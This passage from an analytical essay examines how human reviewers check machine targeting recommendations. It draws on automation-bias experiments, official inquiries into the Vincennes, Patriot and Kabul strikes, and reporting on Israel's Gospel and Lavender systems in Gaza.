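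His argument has some merit, because the experiments tested many people from an army that uses such systems, with a tool resembling the real one. If military personnel automatically deferred to machines over people, the researchers should have seen it in these experiments.

But a preference for human advice doesn't rule out automation bias. Suppose an officer approves 80% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 65% of those that software recommends. If only half of the software's nominations are correct, she trusts it too much, even though she trusts people more. If 95% are correct, she may be refusing many valid targets without good reason. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many of the nominations were wrong and which ones she refused. Shereshevsky's summary compares approvals by source but doesn't give the size of the gap or the number of mistaken targets that were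 approved.

The effect of detailed information is hard to interpret for the same reason. A commenter on Schneier's post who had read the paper wrote that the strike scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data. The lorry's nomination also rested on three pieces of evidence, and listing them would make it more convincing without making it correct. An explanation protects the farmer only if it helps the officer find the error, for example by showing that nobody has linked the phone call to this lorry. If it shows only that there are three sources, it may just remove her doubts. The researchers' remark about more thoughtful evaluation suggests that explanations did more than remove doubts, but thoughtful people can still approve the wrong target when all the evidence they see supports it.

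The same commenter reported that men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, the chance that a wrong nomination is approved depends partly on who is on duty.

Another reader asked whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were observing them. That is a reasonable worry about every experiment here. Refusing a strike in a study has no military consequences, because no commander is waiting for targets and no launcher will fire on a town that night as a result. Approving one doesn't endanger real civilians either, so it isn't obvious whether the setting makes people more or less likely to approve strikes. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations and wants more research on what increases or reduces reliance on AI.

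### Why the results differ

The researchers varied different things and gave their participants different evidence, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What participants had to go on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Adviser, its stated testing, correctness | Partly hidden aircraft | Answers changed in 23% of rounds |
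| *What is Human in Judgment* | The same, for cadets and the public | Partly hidden aircraft | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often |
| Dobos and colleagues | Correct, incorrect or no labels | Video of the scene | No detectable effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Physical or on-screen robot | Uncertain images | Too much trust in the robot |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Human or AI source, expected civilian harm, detail | Intelligence about a proposed strike | Fewer approvals on AI advice |

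The Israeli personnel cared whether a recommendation came from a person or a machine, while the West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often for both. The difference in stakes may explain this. Misidentifying an aircraft in a course survey has no stated consequences, but approving a strike with high expected civilian harm means imagining that one accepts those deaths. People may then want to know that another person has vouched for the intelligence. This explanation is plausible, though in Sato's experiment people trusted a warning system more when the simulated risk was higher.

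What participants could see for themselves probably matters too. The Australian trainees had a clear view and ignored the labels. In the aircraft experiments, people who had done well in practice were generally less likely to switch than people who had done badly. Somebody assessing a proposed strike from intelligence alone can't see the target directly and has to judge by other things, such as the source and detail of the intelligence. If so, people can ignore the machine in some settings and trust it too much in others, and an army can't assume that its own reviewers do either until it knows what evidence they have.

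Researchers can count errors in only some of the experiments. Horowitz and Kahn knew which aircraft were hostile, and Dobos and colleagues knew who was holding a camera, so they could check whether people followed a machine more when it was right than when it was wrong. An experiment that gives people identical information and varies only its source measures which source they prefer to believe.

None of these experiments recreated the workload of a targeting cell. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees saw 12 clips. Although the aircraft appeared for only a few seconds, participants made one decision at a time, with no other work to do and no queue of several hundred decisions. In Skitka's simulator, people who also had to handle a joystick often failed to check the gauges at all. A soldier could distrust AI when a researcher presents a single strike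 and still stop checking after the two-hundredth nomination of a shift. The experiments can therefore be sound without disproving accounts of hurried approval in real operations.

About half the advice about the aircraft was wrong, so participants also had far more chances to disagree with it than an officer would have when reviewing nominations from an accurate target-recognition system.

### Three officers who each approve 70 strikes

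Suppose software nominates 100 targets, 20 of them wrong, and three officers each approve 70. Judged by their approvals alone, the officers are equally averse to the machine. The first refuses nominations at random because she dislikes AI and has no other information. The second checks each nomination against footage from another aircraft. The third refuses nominations with poor images, but most of the wrong ones have sharp images and convincing paperwork.

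| How the officer refuses | Wrong nominations refused | Valid targets refused | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 24 | 14 | 20% |
| By checking other footage | 18 | 12 | 2 | 3% |
| By image quality | 2 | 28 | 18 | 26% |

The officer who checks other footage has a catch rate of 90%, and the one who goes by image quality has a rate of 10%. An experimenter who counted only approvals would find no difference between them. Psychologists therefore separate a person's general willingness to say yes from the ability to tell different kinds of cases apart. Lower approval of machine advice shows that people are less willing to say yes, but not whether they can tell a launcher from a load of pipes.

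Unwillingness alone does some good, since the officer who refuses at random still prevents six wrongful strikes, though she also rejects 24 valid targets. But this benefit lasts only as long as the commander accepts fewer strikes. If he wants 80, the software can supply about 114 nominations of the same quality instead of 100. She then approves 80 of them, including 16 wrong ones, the same number as if she had approved 80 of the original 100. If the extra nominations come from further down the ranked list, where precision is lower, she approves more than 16 wrong ones.

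The Israeli participants' greater caution when expected civilian harm was high could also save lives when the software's nomination is correct. A strike on a command post in a block of flats can kill dozens of bystanders, and an officer who hesitates because software nominated the target may spare them. But this protection depends on weighing expected civilian harm, so it covers only the civilians whom somebody has counted.

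The estimate of civilian deaths for the farmer's lorry was zero because it left out the driver. An officer who distrusts software more when more civilian deaths are expected would therefore find no reason in the file to be more suspicious.

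## Official investigations of misidentified targets

No lives were at risk in these experiments, but official investigators have studied real cases in which people killed friendly forces or civilians after mistaking them for an enemy. In three of the best known, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a US Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, and a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. The missile systems in the first two cases predate modern image recognition, but in all three a person made the decision to fire.

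### A British jet that the computer took for a missile

At 2.48 in the morning of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a US Patriot crew shot it down, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at the battery. An automatic radio query known as IFF (identification friend or foe) got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

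The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The crew could not use the missing IFF reply as separate confirmation of the symbol on their screen, because it had already contributed to that symbol.

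The Tornado's lack of an IFF reply was also misleading. The inquiry concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that the airmen didn't know about it. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted set of IFF codes, but the battery didn't have them loaded.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it fired by itself. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

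The army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the aircraft had been a missile, as the symbol on their screen indicated, waiting could have killed them.

US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training. The American account makes the accident look like bad luck, but the RAF inquiry shows how many earlier decisions had left the crew with a wrong symbol and few ways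 to question it.

Less is public about the second aircraft, a US Navy Hornet, whose pilot also died. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot misidentified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. It warns that the data were often too limited to establish the exact causes. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified track.

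The board also describes a severe base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The crews shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, yet two of the 11 targets in the board's account were friendly. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all, since almost anything flying over Iraq was American or British. The crews' training didn't reflect how common friendly aircraft were. The board describes a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks, in which trusting the software quickly could save many lives.

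This can fairly be called automation bias, since the crews relied on the system more than its reliability warranted. But the crew that fired on the Tornado was following its army training, and there is no sign that it ignored contrary evidence. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would have helped only if it had made them wait or call someone who could see more.

### What Aegis showed about Iran Air Flight 655

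On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser's missiles hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a network of radar, computers and displays for air defence. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one that was climbing, but that the crew didn't seem to recognise this. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) confirms that Aegis recorded the climb, but not that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft,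 and that this remained "a matter for human judgment".

Aegis recorded an IFF code of the kind that civilian aircraft use. The code was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove the aircraft was one, since military aircraft can send such codes too, and Iranian military aircraft had done so. Meanwhile, an operator had entered the new track as "unknown, assumed enemy".

The mistaken identification as an F-14 fighter came from another device. About three minutes after take-off, a sailor responsible for identification reported a military IFF code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His device picked up replies from a particular area, which did not move with the aircraft he had selected. He had apparently left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. The investigators thought the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there,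 with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying the signal to the ship. The sailor had therefore attributed a real signal to the wrong aircraft. Another crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on the large shared display.

After that, what the crew believed and what the computer recorded moved further apart:

| Minutes after take-off | Recorded position (nautical miles from ship) | What the crew reported or later recalled |
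|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 miles away, at 6,160 feet | A possible F-14 |
| 4 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | An F-14, though one officer said "possible" airliner |
| 6 | 16 miles away, at 11,230 feet | Correct altitudes, then reports of a descent |
| 7 (launch) | 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet | Altitudes of roughly 6,000 to 10,000 feet |

### How a climbing airliner seemed to dive

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

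Their routine may have strengthened this expectation. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so a sailor who heard a challenge had good reason to expect a military aircraft. There were at least 1,775 civilian flights in one week that July, but crews normally had no reason to challenge them. The Airbus had left 27 minutes late. The captain was used to seeing airliners at the centre of the air corridor, and the Airbus was a few miles from it, though still well inside the 20-mile-wide corridor.

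The captain also counted the aircraft's failure to answer repeated warnings as a sign of hostility, as the Patriot crew later did with the Tornado's silence. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency, and the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

In the last minute or so, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was losing height, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, also suggested that, because the distance to the aircraft was falling, the petty officer may have read out distances that his listeners took for altitudes, or may have confused the two himself.

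The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed on the report of a descent without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. The large displays the captain was watching couldn't show altitude, and he was also directing the gun battle. Three other crew members supported the report, but it isn't clear that they reached this conclusion independently.

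The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it was emitting no military radar signals and partly because of what he knew about F-14s. Some of his crew thought it was a pilgrim flight. But the Sides was in a much easier position, since it was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

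Senior officers disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. General Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired even if everyone had known that the aircraft was climbing, because an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship would still have been a possible attacker.

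If Crowe was right, accurate data and a crew that read it correctly would not have saved the passengers, because under the rule he describes, doubt about a target counts in favour of firing. The captain would have needed, in less than four minutes, positive evidence that the aircraft was civilian. Crowe had an institutional interest in defending the captain, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

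### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

The Kabul strike took place on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans. US forces were looking for another attacker. They believed that a car held Islamic State fighters and explosives (Stars and Stripes, 2021). In fact, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, drove the car, a white Toyota Corolla. The strike killed him, two other men and seven children. The youngest three were aged two, three and three, according to a statement on the website of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC).

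Lieutenant General Sami Said, inspector general of the US Air Force, who had no part in the operation, led the investigation. His team interviewed 29 people, and he attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found no crime and no violation of the law of war.

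The errors arose while a drone watched Ahmadi for eight hours, The Intercept (2021) reported. That is far longer than either missile crew had, but confirmation bias can make observers more confident in a mistaken judgement the longer they watch. Suppose observers start with even odds that a driver is a bomber, and then see him do eight harmless things that an aid worker would do just as often. The odds should stay even. If the observers instead treat each act as one and a half times as likely for a bomber, the odds reach about 26 to one, or 96%.

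Said's team also found a child in the footage from two minutes before the launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," he said, according to CBS News. He told The Washington Times (2021) and other reporters that analysts could easily have missed the child in real time. Noticing the child might have delayed the strike and saved lives, but it would not have shown that Ahmadi was an aid worker. The strike team might have waited until he was alone to strike. A search for bystanders, like the estimate of civilian deaths for the farmer's lorry, assumes that the target is correct.

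Said's published findings do not indicate that AI identified the car. He faulted the "interpretation" of the intelligence (Roque 2021, for Janes) and described people misjudging what they saw. Software may still have processed some of the video. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* notes that the full report is classified and that the public received only a one-page fact sheet. On the public evidence, Kabul shows that people can misidentify a target without a machine's label to mislead them. An army that gave up targeting software would still need protection against this kind of error.

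### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, sailors on the Vincennes misread accurate data, and the Kabul team drew a false conclusion from its own observations. These failures call for different remedies. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended more human oversight and control. On the Vincennes, people already had control, and the computer's altitude reading was more accurate than theirs. A general instruction to trust the machine less would have made sense for the Patriot crew, but it could have encouraged the mistake on the Vincennes and might have changed nothing in Kabul.

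All three teams could have used a second opinion from someone who didn't share their initial assumption. Such opinions are easily lost, as the Vincennes incident shows. When an officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft might be an airliner, the captain raised his hand to acknowledge the warning and the engagement continued. On the Sides, one man recalled that he and a colleague had reported a pilgrim flight to the officer in charge of tactical action, but that officer didn't recall hearing it. A dissenting view can protect civilians only if it reaches the person deciding and obliges them to check before firing.

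Crowe suggested that the large screens should show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. This modest change would have let the captain see the climb himself instead of relying on a chain of shouted reports.

### What investigators can and cannot find out

Investigators can compare what people remember with what equipment recorded. In the first official account of the Vincennes shootdown, which relied on the ship's reports, Crowe described the Airbus as diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes showed that both claims were wrong. They also explained why several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The aircraft passed through roughly that height while falling, about half a minute after the missile hit. The witnesses were not necessarily lying, but without the tapes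 their agreement would have looked like strong evidence.

The tapes also didn't record what the captain and his air-defence adviser had on their consoles, so nobody can establish exactly what either man could see when he made his decision. A useful record for targeting software would have to include the reviewer's screen as well as the software's output.

Investigators also know the outcome of the strike they are reviewing, and a small figure in the footage is much easier to find once they know that children died. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that Said acknowledged he had weeks to study the data, while the strike team had hours.

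Even the most thorough investigation can't show what share of wrong nominations human reviewers catch, because it starts from an attack that went ahead. Suppose one army's reviewers face 100 wrong nominations and stop 95, while another's face five and stop none. Each army carries out five wrongful strikes, so both sets of investigators see five cases in which human review failed, although the first army's reviewers caught 95% of wrong nominations and the second's caught none.

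The causes investigators find are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Finding confirmation bias in a failed strike doesn't show that the bias is more common in failures, since the officers behind successful strikes may be just as prone to it. Said repeatedly advised reporters not to generalise from what he called a "very unique" strike, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises deep questions about how the programme works. To settle this, someone would have to examine a sample of other strikes just as closely, including recorded successes and strikes that officers called off.

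Some failures are more likely to be investigated than others. The Vincennes first reported that it had shot down an F-14. More than seven hours later, a report from the regional command mentioned that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. An airline will notice if a scheduled flight with 290 people on board fails to arrive, as will an air force if a Tornado doesn't return. But if a missile kills a farmer on an empty road and the analysts record "launcher destroyed", there may be nobody with the standing to make them review the strike.

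## Testimony and reporting on Israeli targeting in Gaza

The war in Gaza began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. Most public knowledge of Israel's targeting software in the war comes from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, and from the military's replies. The investigators of the Vincennes shootdown, by contrast, could check the crew's memories against the ship's tapes.

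### Gospel and Lavender

According to IEMed (2025), a research institute on the Mediterranean, the Israeli military uses Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to build profiles of fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender to build profiles of people. In a December 2024 investigation, the Washington Post described Gospel as an umbrella system that draws on hundreds of algorithms. One searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that militants used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to a militant group.

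Gospel makes a mistake when it nominates a building with no military use, and Lavender makes one when it nominates a man who isn't a fighter. The two kinds of mistake overlap for homes, because Gospel also recommends strikes on houses where suspected militants live, according to intelligence sources cited in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine in November 2023. Such a nomination can be wrong about the man or about his address.

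The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has been open about using Gospel, announcing in November 2023 that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. It describes Gospel as technology that supports intelligence analysis (IDF, 2024). Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza before it had the system, and 100 a day with it in the 2021 war. The dispute is mainly about Lavender and how carefully people checked its output.

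### Six officers' account of Lavender

The main account is *‘Lavender’*, which +972 Magazine published with its partner Local Call on 3 April 2024. Its sources are six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for similar features in everyone else. People familiar with the system told The Washington Post that a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address and phone number. Civilians also change address and phone number in wartime. By late November 2023, 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes, according to UN figures, so many of them will have come to look more like the militants in the training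 data.

Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. The figure counts people marked, not people attacked or killed. An officer identified in the article as B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the number kept changing with the score the army required. He said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold."

In earlier wars, the army had targeted only senior commanders for bombing at home, after a long check of each man. After 7 October, the officers said, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target to be bombed at home, whatever his rank. That gave it tens of thousands of people to find, far more than its staff could handle individually, and by their account commanders then turned to software to find them.

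The officers also said that the army preferred to strike marked men at home, usually at night, because they were easier to locate there. A tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a man entered his house. The army used unguided bombs on junior militants to save expensive ones, which usually meant destroying the whole house. One officer said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and another said up to 15. B. recalled a limit of 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions when the target was a senior commander.

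The six disagree about how long this lasted. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. But others said the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and an officer called A. said the high civilian limit applied for most of his service. If E. is right about the whole army, it stopped the mass bombing of junior militants at about the time the others say it began to rely on the lists. The officers may have worked in different units. Either way, their testimony can't show how many strikes followed this procedure.

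### Where the 10% error rate came from

The officers said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred nominations by hand before approving the lists, and found 90% of them correct. If this estimate of Lavender's precision held for all 37,000 nominations, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. With a sample of 300, the margin of error around that figure would run from roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

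Chance is probably a smaller problem than the uncertainty over what the staff counted as correct. The article reports that the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, but later that the other 10% were not members of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a ministry clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff used an equally loose definition when checking the sample, they would have counted nominations of clerks and civil defence workers as correct, and the real error rate would be higher than 10%.

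The rate must also have changed with the threshold. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to nominate police officers and civil defence staff. A sample taken at a strict threshold would be a poor guide to those nominations.

A rough check suggests that 90% accuracy is too high a figure for the longest list. If 90% of its 37,000 nominations were correct, Lavender had found 33,300 militants. According to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated at the time that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. The figures don't contradict each other, because Lavender also marked members of Islamic Jihad. But unless the estimate was much too low, Lavender would have had to find most of the militants in Gaza while being wrong only one time in ten. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations,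 which makes that harder to believe.

### What a check for a male voice could catch

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, and remarked that it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. The 20 seconds didn't include the examination of expected civilian deaths, which came afterwards. According to the article's sources, this was the only human check of a junior target's identity.

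The army assumed that the military wings had no women, so it treated a woman on the list as the machine's mistake. Checking that a target was male was a sensible way to catch such mistakes, because it was quick and would rarely have ruled out a valid target, but it couldn't confirm that a man was a militant.

Suppose Lavender nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only that each target is male will reject the 20 women, or 20% of the errors, and approve 980 people, of whom 80 (about 8%) are civilians. Even if half the wrong nominations were women, the officer would still approve 50 civilian men among 950 people. The check cannot catch a wrongly nominated man, however attentive the officer is.

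The sources described several kinds of mistake that Lavender made, and the check would have stopped few of them:

| Mistake | Would a check for a man stop it? | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A militant's phone is now with his wife | Usually | The same check |
| His phone is now with his son or brother | No | A recent photograph of whoever has the phone |
| A man has the same name and nickname as a militant | No | Family and address records |
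| A policeman's calls resemble a militant's | No | Evidence of his job |
| The marked man has left the house | No | A second look just before the strike |

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved a phone that a militant had passed to a son, a brother or another man. In such a case the file may be wrong only about who has the phone now, so an officer could reread it carefully without finding the error.

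According to the officers, the army told them to treat the machine's output almost as an order, with no duty to look at the underlying intelligence, and it knew about the 10% error rate. One source, who defended the practice, said that verifying a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time. It would be a stretch to call this automation bias, because the officers were following a procedure rather than drifting into trusting the machine too much. Training in the dangers of automation bias would therefore have changed little. The army's instructions also help to explain why these accounts differ from the findings of Shereshevsky and his colleagues, whose Israeli participants were reluctant to approve strikes on an AI's advice, because those participants could refuse without disobeying anyone.

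B. also said he relied on the statistics because he trusted them more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. This is a serious argument, since a vengeful reviewer may well approve more than the evidence supports, but it doesn't show that a 20-second check was the best alternative. Officers who had not just lost friends could have reviewed the same nominations, or commanders could have demanded fewer.

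### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejected much of this in a statement, which The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law.

The military said that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions.

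On civilian deaths, the military said its procedures require it to assess military advantage and expected collateral damage for each target individually, rather than for whole categories of strikes. Commanders judge proportionality on the information they have beforehand. The military said that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that its aircraft calculate a precise release point for them, and that most of the munitions it uses are guided. It also blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools. The six officers partly agreed with this last point, but said most of the men they bombed at home were not engaged in military activity there.

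The military's and the officers' accounts can both be partly true. A directive describes what analysts must do, while the officers described what they did. An analyst can also turn a database into a list of nominations by sorting it, if it holds a score for each person. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly consistent for similar reasons, and identifies the main issue as whether anyone vets the targets after the machine's initial screening.

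But the testimony and the army's statements do conflict on some points. They disagree on whether the army approved the lists without requiring independent checks, and allowing a fixed number of civilian deaths per junior militant is incompatible with assessing each strike individually. The army's denial that any system tries to predict who is a terrorist is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an officer introduced as Colonel Yoav, who headed the data science centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, he described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. He didn't call the tool Lavender, and he was speaking before the war, so the lecture shows only that the military had a tool of this kind.

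The Israeli military rejected the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". That denial could be true even if the military had bombed a large number of men marked as targets at home.

### From three minutes to five hours

The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, describes a less uniform process. In the first days of the war, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's target centre. Many of the analysts had to vet nominations from Gospel and Lavender, which could take from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the army had previously required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war.

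One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming Lavender's prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. That person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said the army "sometimes cut all the work."

The soldier also described a better check, in which software compared real-time photographs of people inside their homes with pictures of known Hamas members. He wouldn't describe how the military obtained the photographs. The matches seemed accurate. This check could catch the passed-on phone, because the brother's face wouldn't match. It couldn't show that the man was still a member, which worried some soldiers.

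Senior commanders had less information than the analysts. According to a former senior official, they didn't learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who wanted to be especially cautious with software recommendations wouldn't have known which ones they were.

The military told the newspaper that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. That may well be true, and the officers who spoke to +972 didn't deny it, though one of them, B., called himself a stamp of approval.

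In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin write that initial reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Their only source is the Washington Post investigation, which partly supports them. If vetting could take three minutes or five hours, a 20-second check was not the rule everywhere. But the same investigation reports that operators at certain times checked only that the target was male, and that some attacks had no corroboration, so it doesn't refute B.'s account of his own work.

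The accepted confidence levels don't rule out hurried checks either. A commander who has decided that 90% is good enough has little reason to order a careful review of each name, and the officers said the procedure came about this way. The footnote is persuasive about who was responsible, since Lavender didn't set the threshold or the length of the check.

### Misidentification, civilian limits and the number of strikes

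Civilians can die because the army attacks the wrong person, because it accepts many bystander deaths for the right one, or because it carries out a very large number of strikes. In a simple model with one intended target per strike:

civilian deaths = strikes × (bystanders killed per strike + share of targets who are civilians)

Very different wars can then produce the same total:

| Strikes | Bystanders killed per strike | Wrong targets | Civilian deaths | Deaths in strikes on wrong targets |
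|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 10% | 5,100 | 600 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 40% | 5,100 | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 70% | 5,100 | 4,200 |

If the army did not replace the avoided strikes with others, perfect identification would save 600 people in the first war and 4,200 in the third. Knowing only that 5,100 civilians had died would not be enough to tell which war it was.

Even complete figures would not assign every death to a single cause. In the first war, perfect identification would have prevented 600 deaths and sparing all bystanders would have prevented 5,000, which adds up to more than the 5,100 who died. Both figures include the 500 bystanders killed alongside wrongly identified men, because either change would have saved them.

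Actual death tolls are less informative. Gaza health officials counted 45,000 dead by December 2024, more than half of them women and children, but their figures don't separate civilians from combatants, and the Israeli military disputes them. The figures also combine deaths from strikes on Lavender's nominations with deaths from every other kind of attack.

A high share of women and children among the dead doesn't point to misidentification either, because bombing family homes can produce one even without AI. The officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If the bomb kills them all, ten of the 11 dead are civilians although the nomination was correct. After the 2014 war, years before Lavender existed, an Associated Press investigation found that about 89% of the people killed in airstrikes on family homes were unarmed residents, according to +972 Magazine.

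The limits on civilian deaths protected people only as far as staff could count them. The officers told +972 Magazine that software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If two houses each had ten residents and half the neighbourhood has left, the software estimates five people in each. If one house is in fact empty and all ten people are still in the other, a limit of five permits a strike on both. One source said they had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

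A soldier told The Washington Post about a similar method used for some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. His unit estimated how many people remained in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, and the software showed green if estimated occupancy was 25% or less. A commander then decided whether to bomb. The soldier pointed out that the method ignored flat batteries and children without phones. If only half the people had a working phone, an estimate of 25% would mean that 50% were still at home.

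The Israeli military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021 and just over 100 in 2014. The Gospel software seems to have sustained this pace more than it set it. In the first five days the army attacked 2,687 targets, more than 530 a day, and according to the Washington Post it was then drawing on a bank of targets it had built up over years. Gospel refilled the bank when it ran low, though it had probably supplied some of the earlier targets too.

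Nearly half of those 2,687 were what the military calls power targets, such as high-rises and public buildings. The November 2023 sources said that they were struck largely to put pressure on civilians, while the air force's chief of staff said that every one had a legitimate military target. Recognising militants more accurately would not settle that disagreement.

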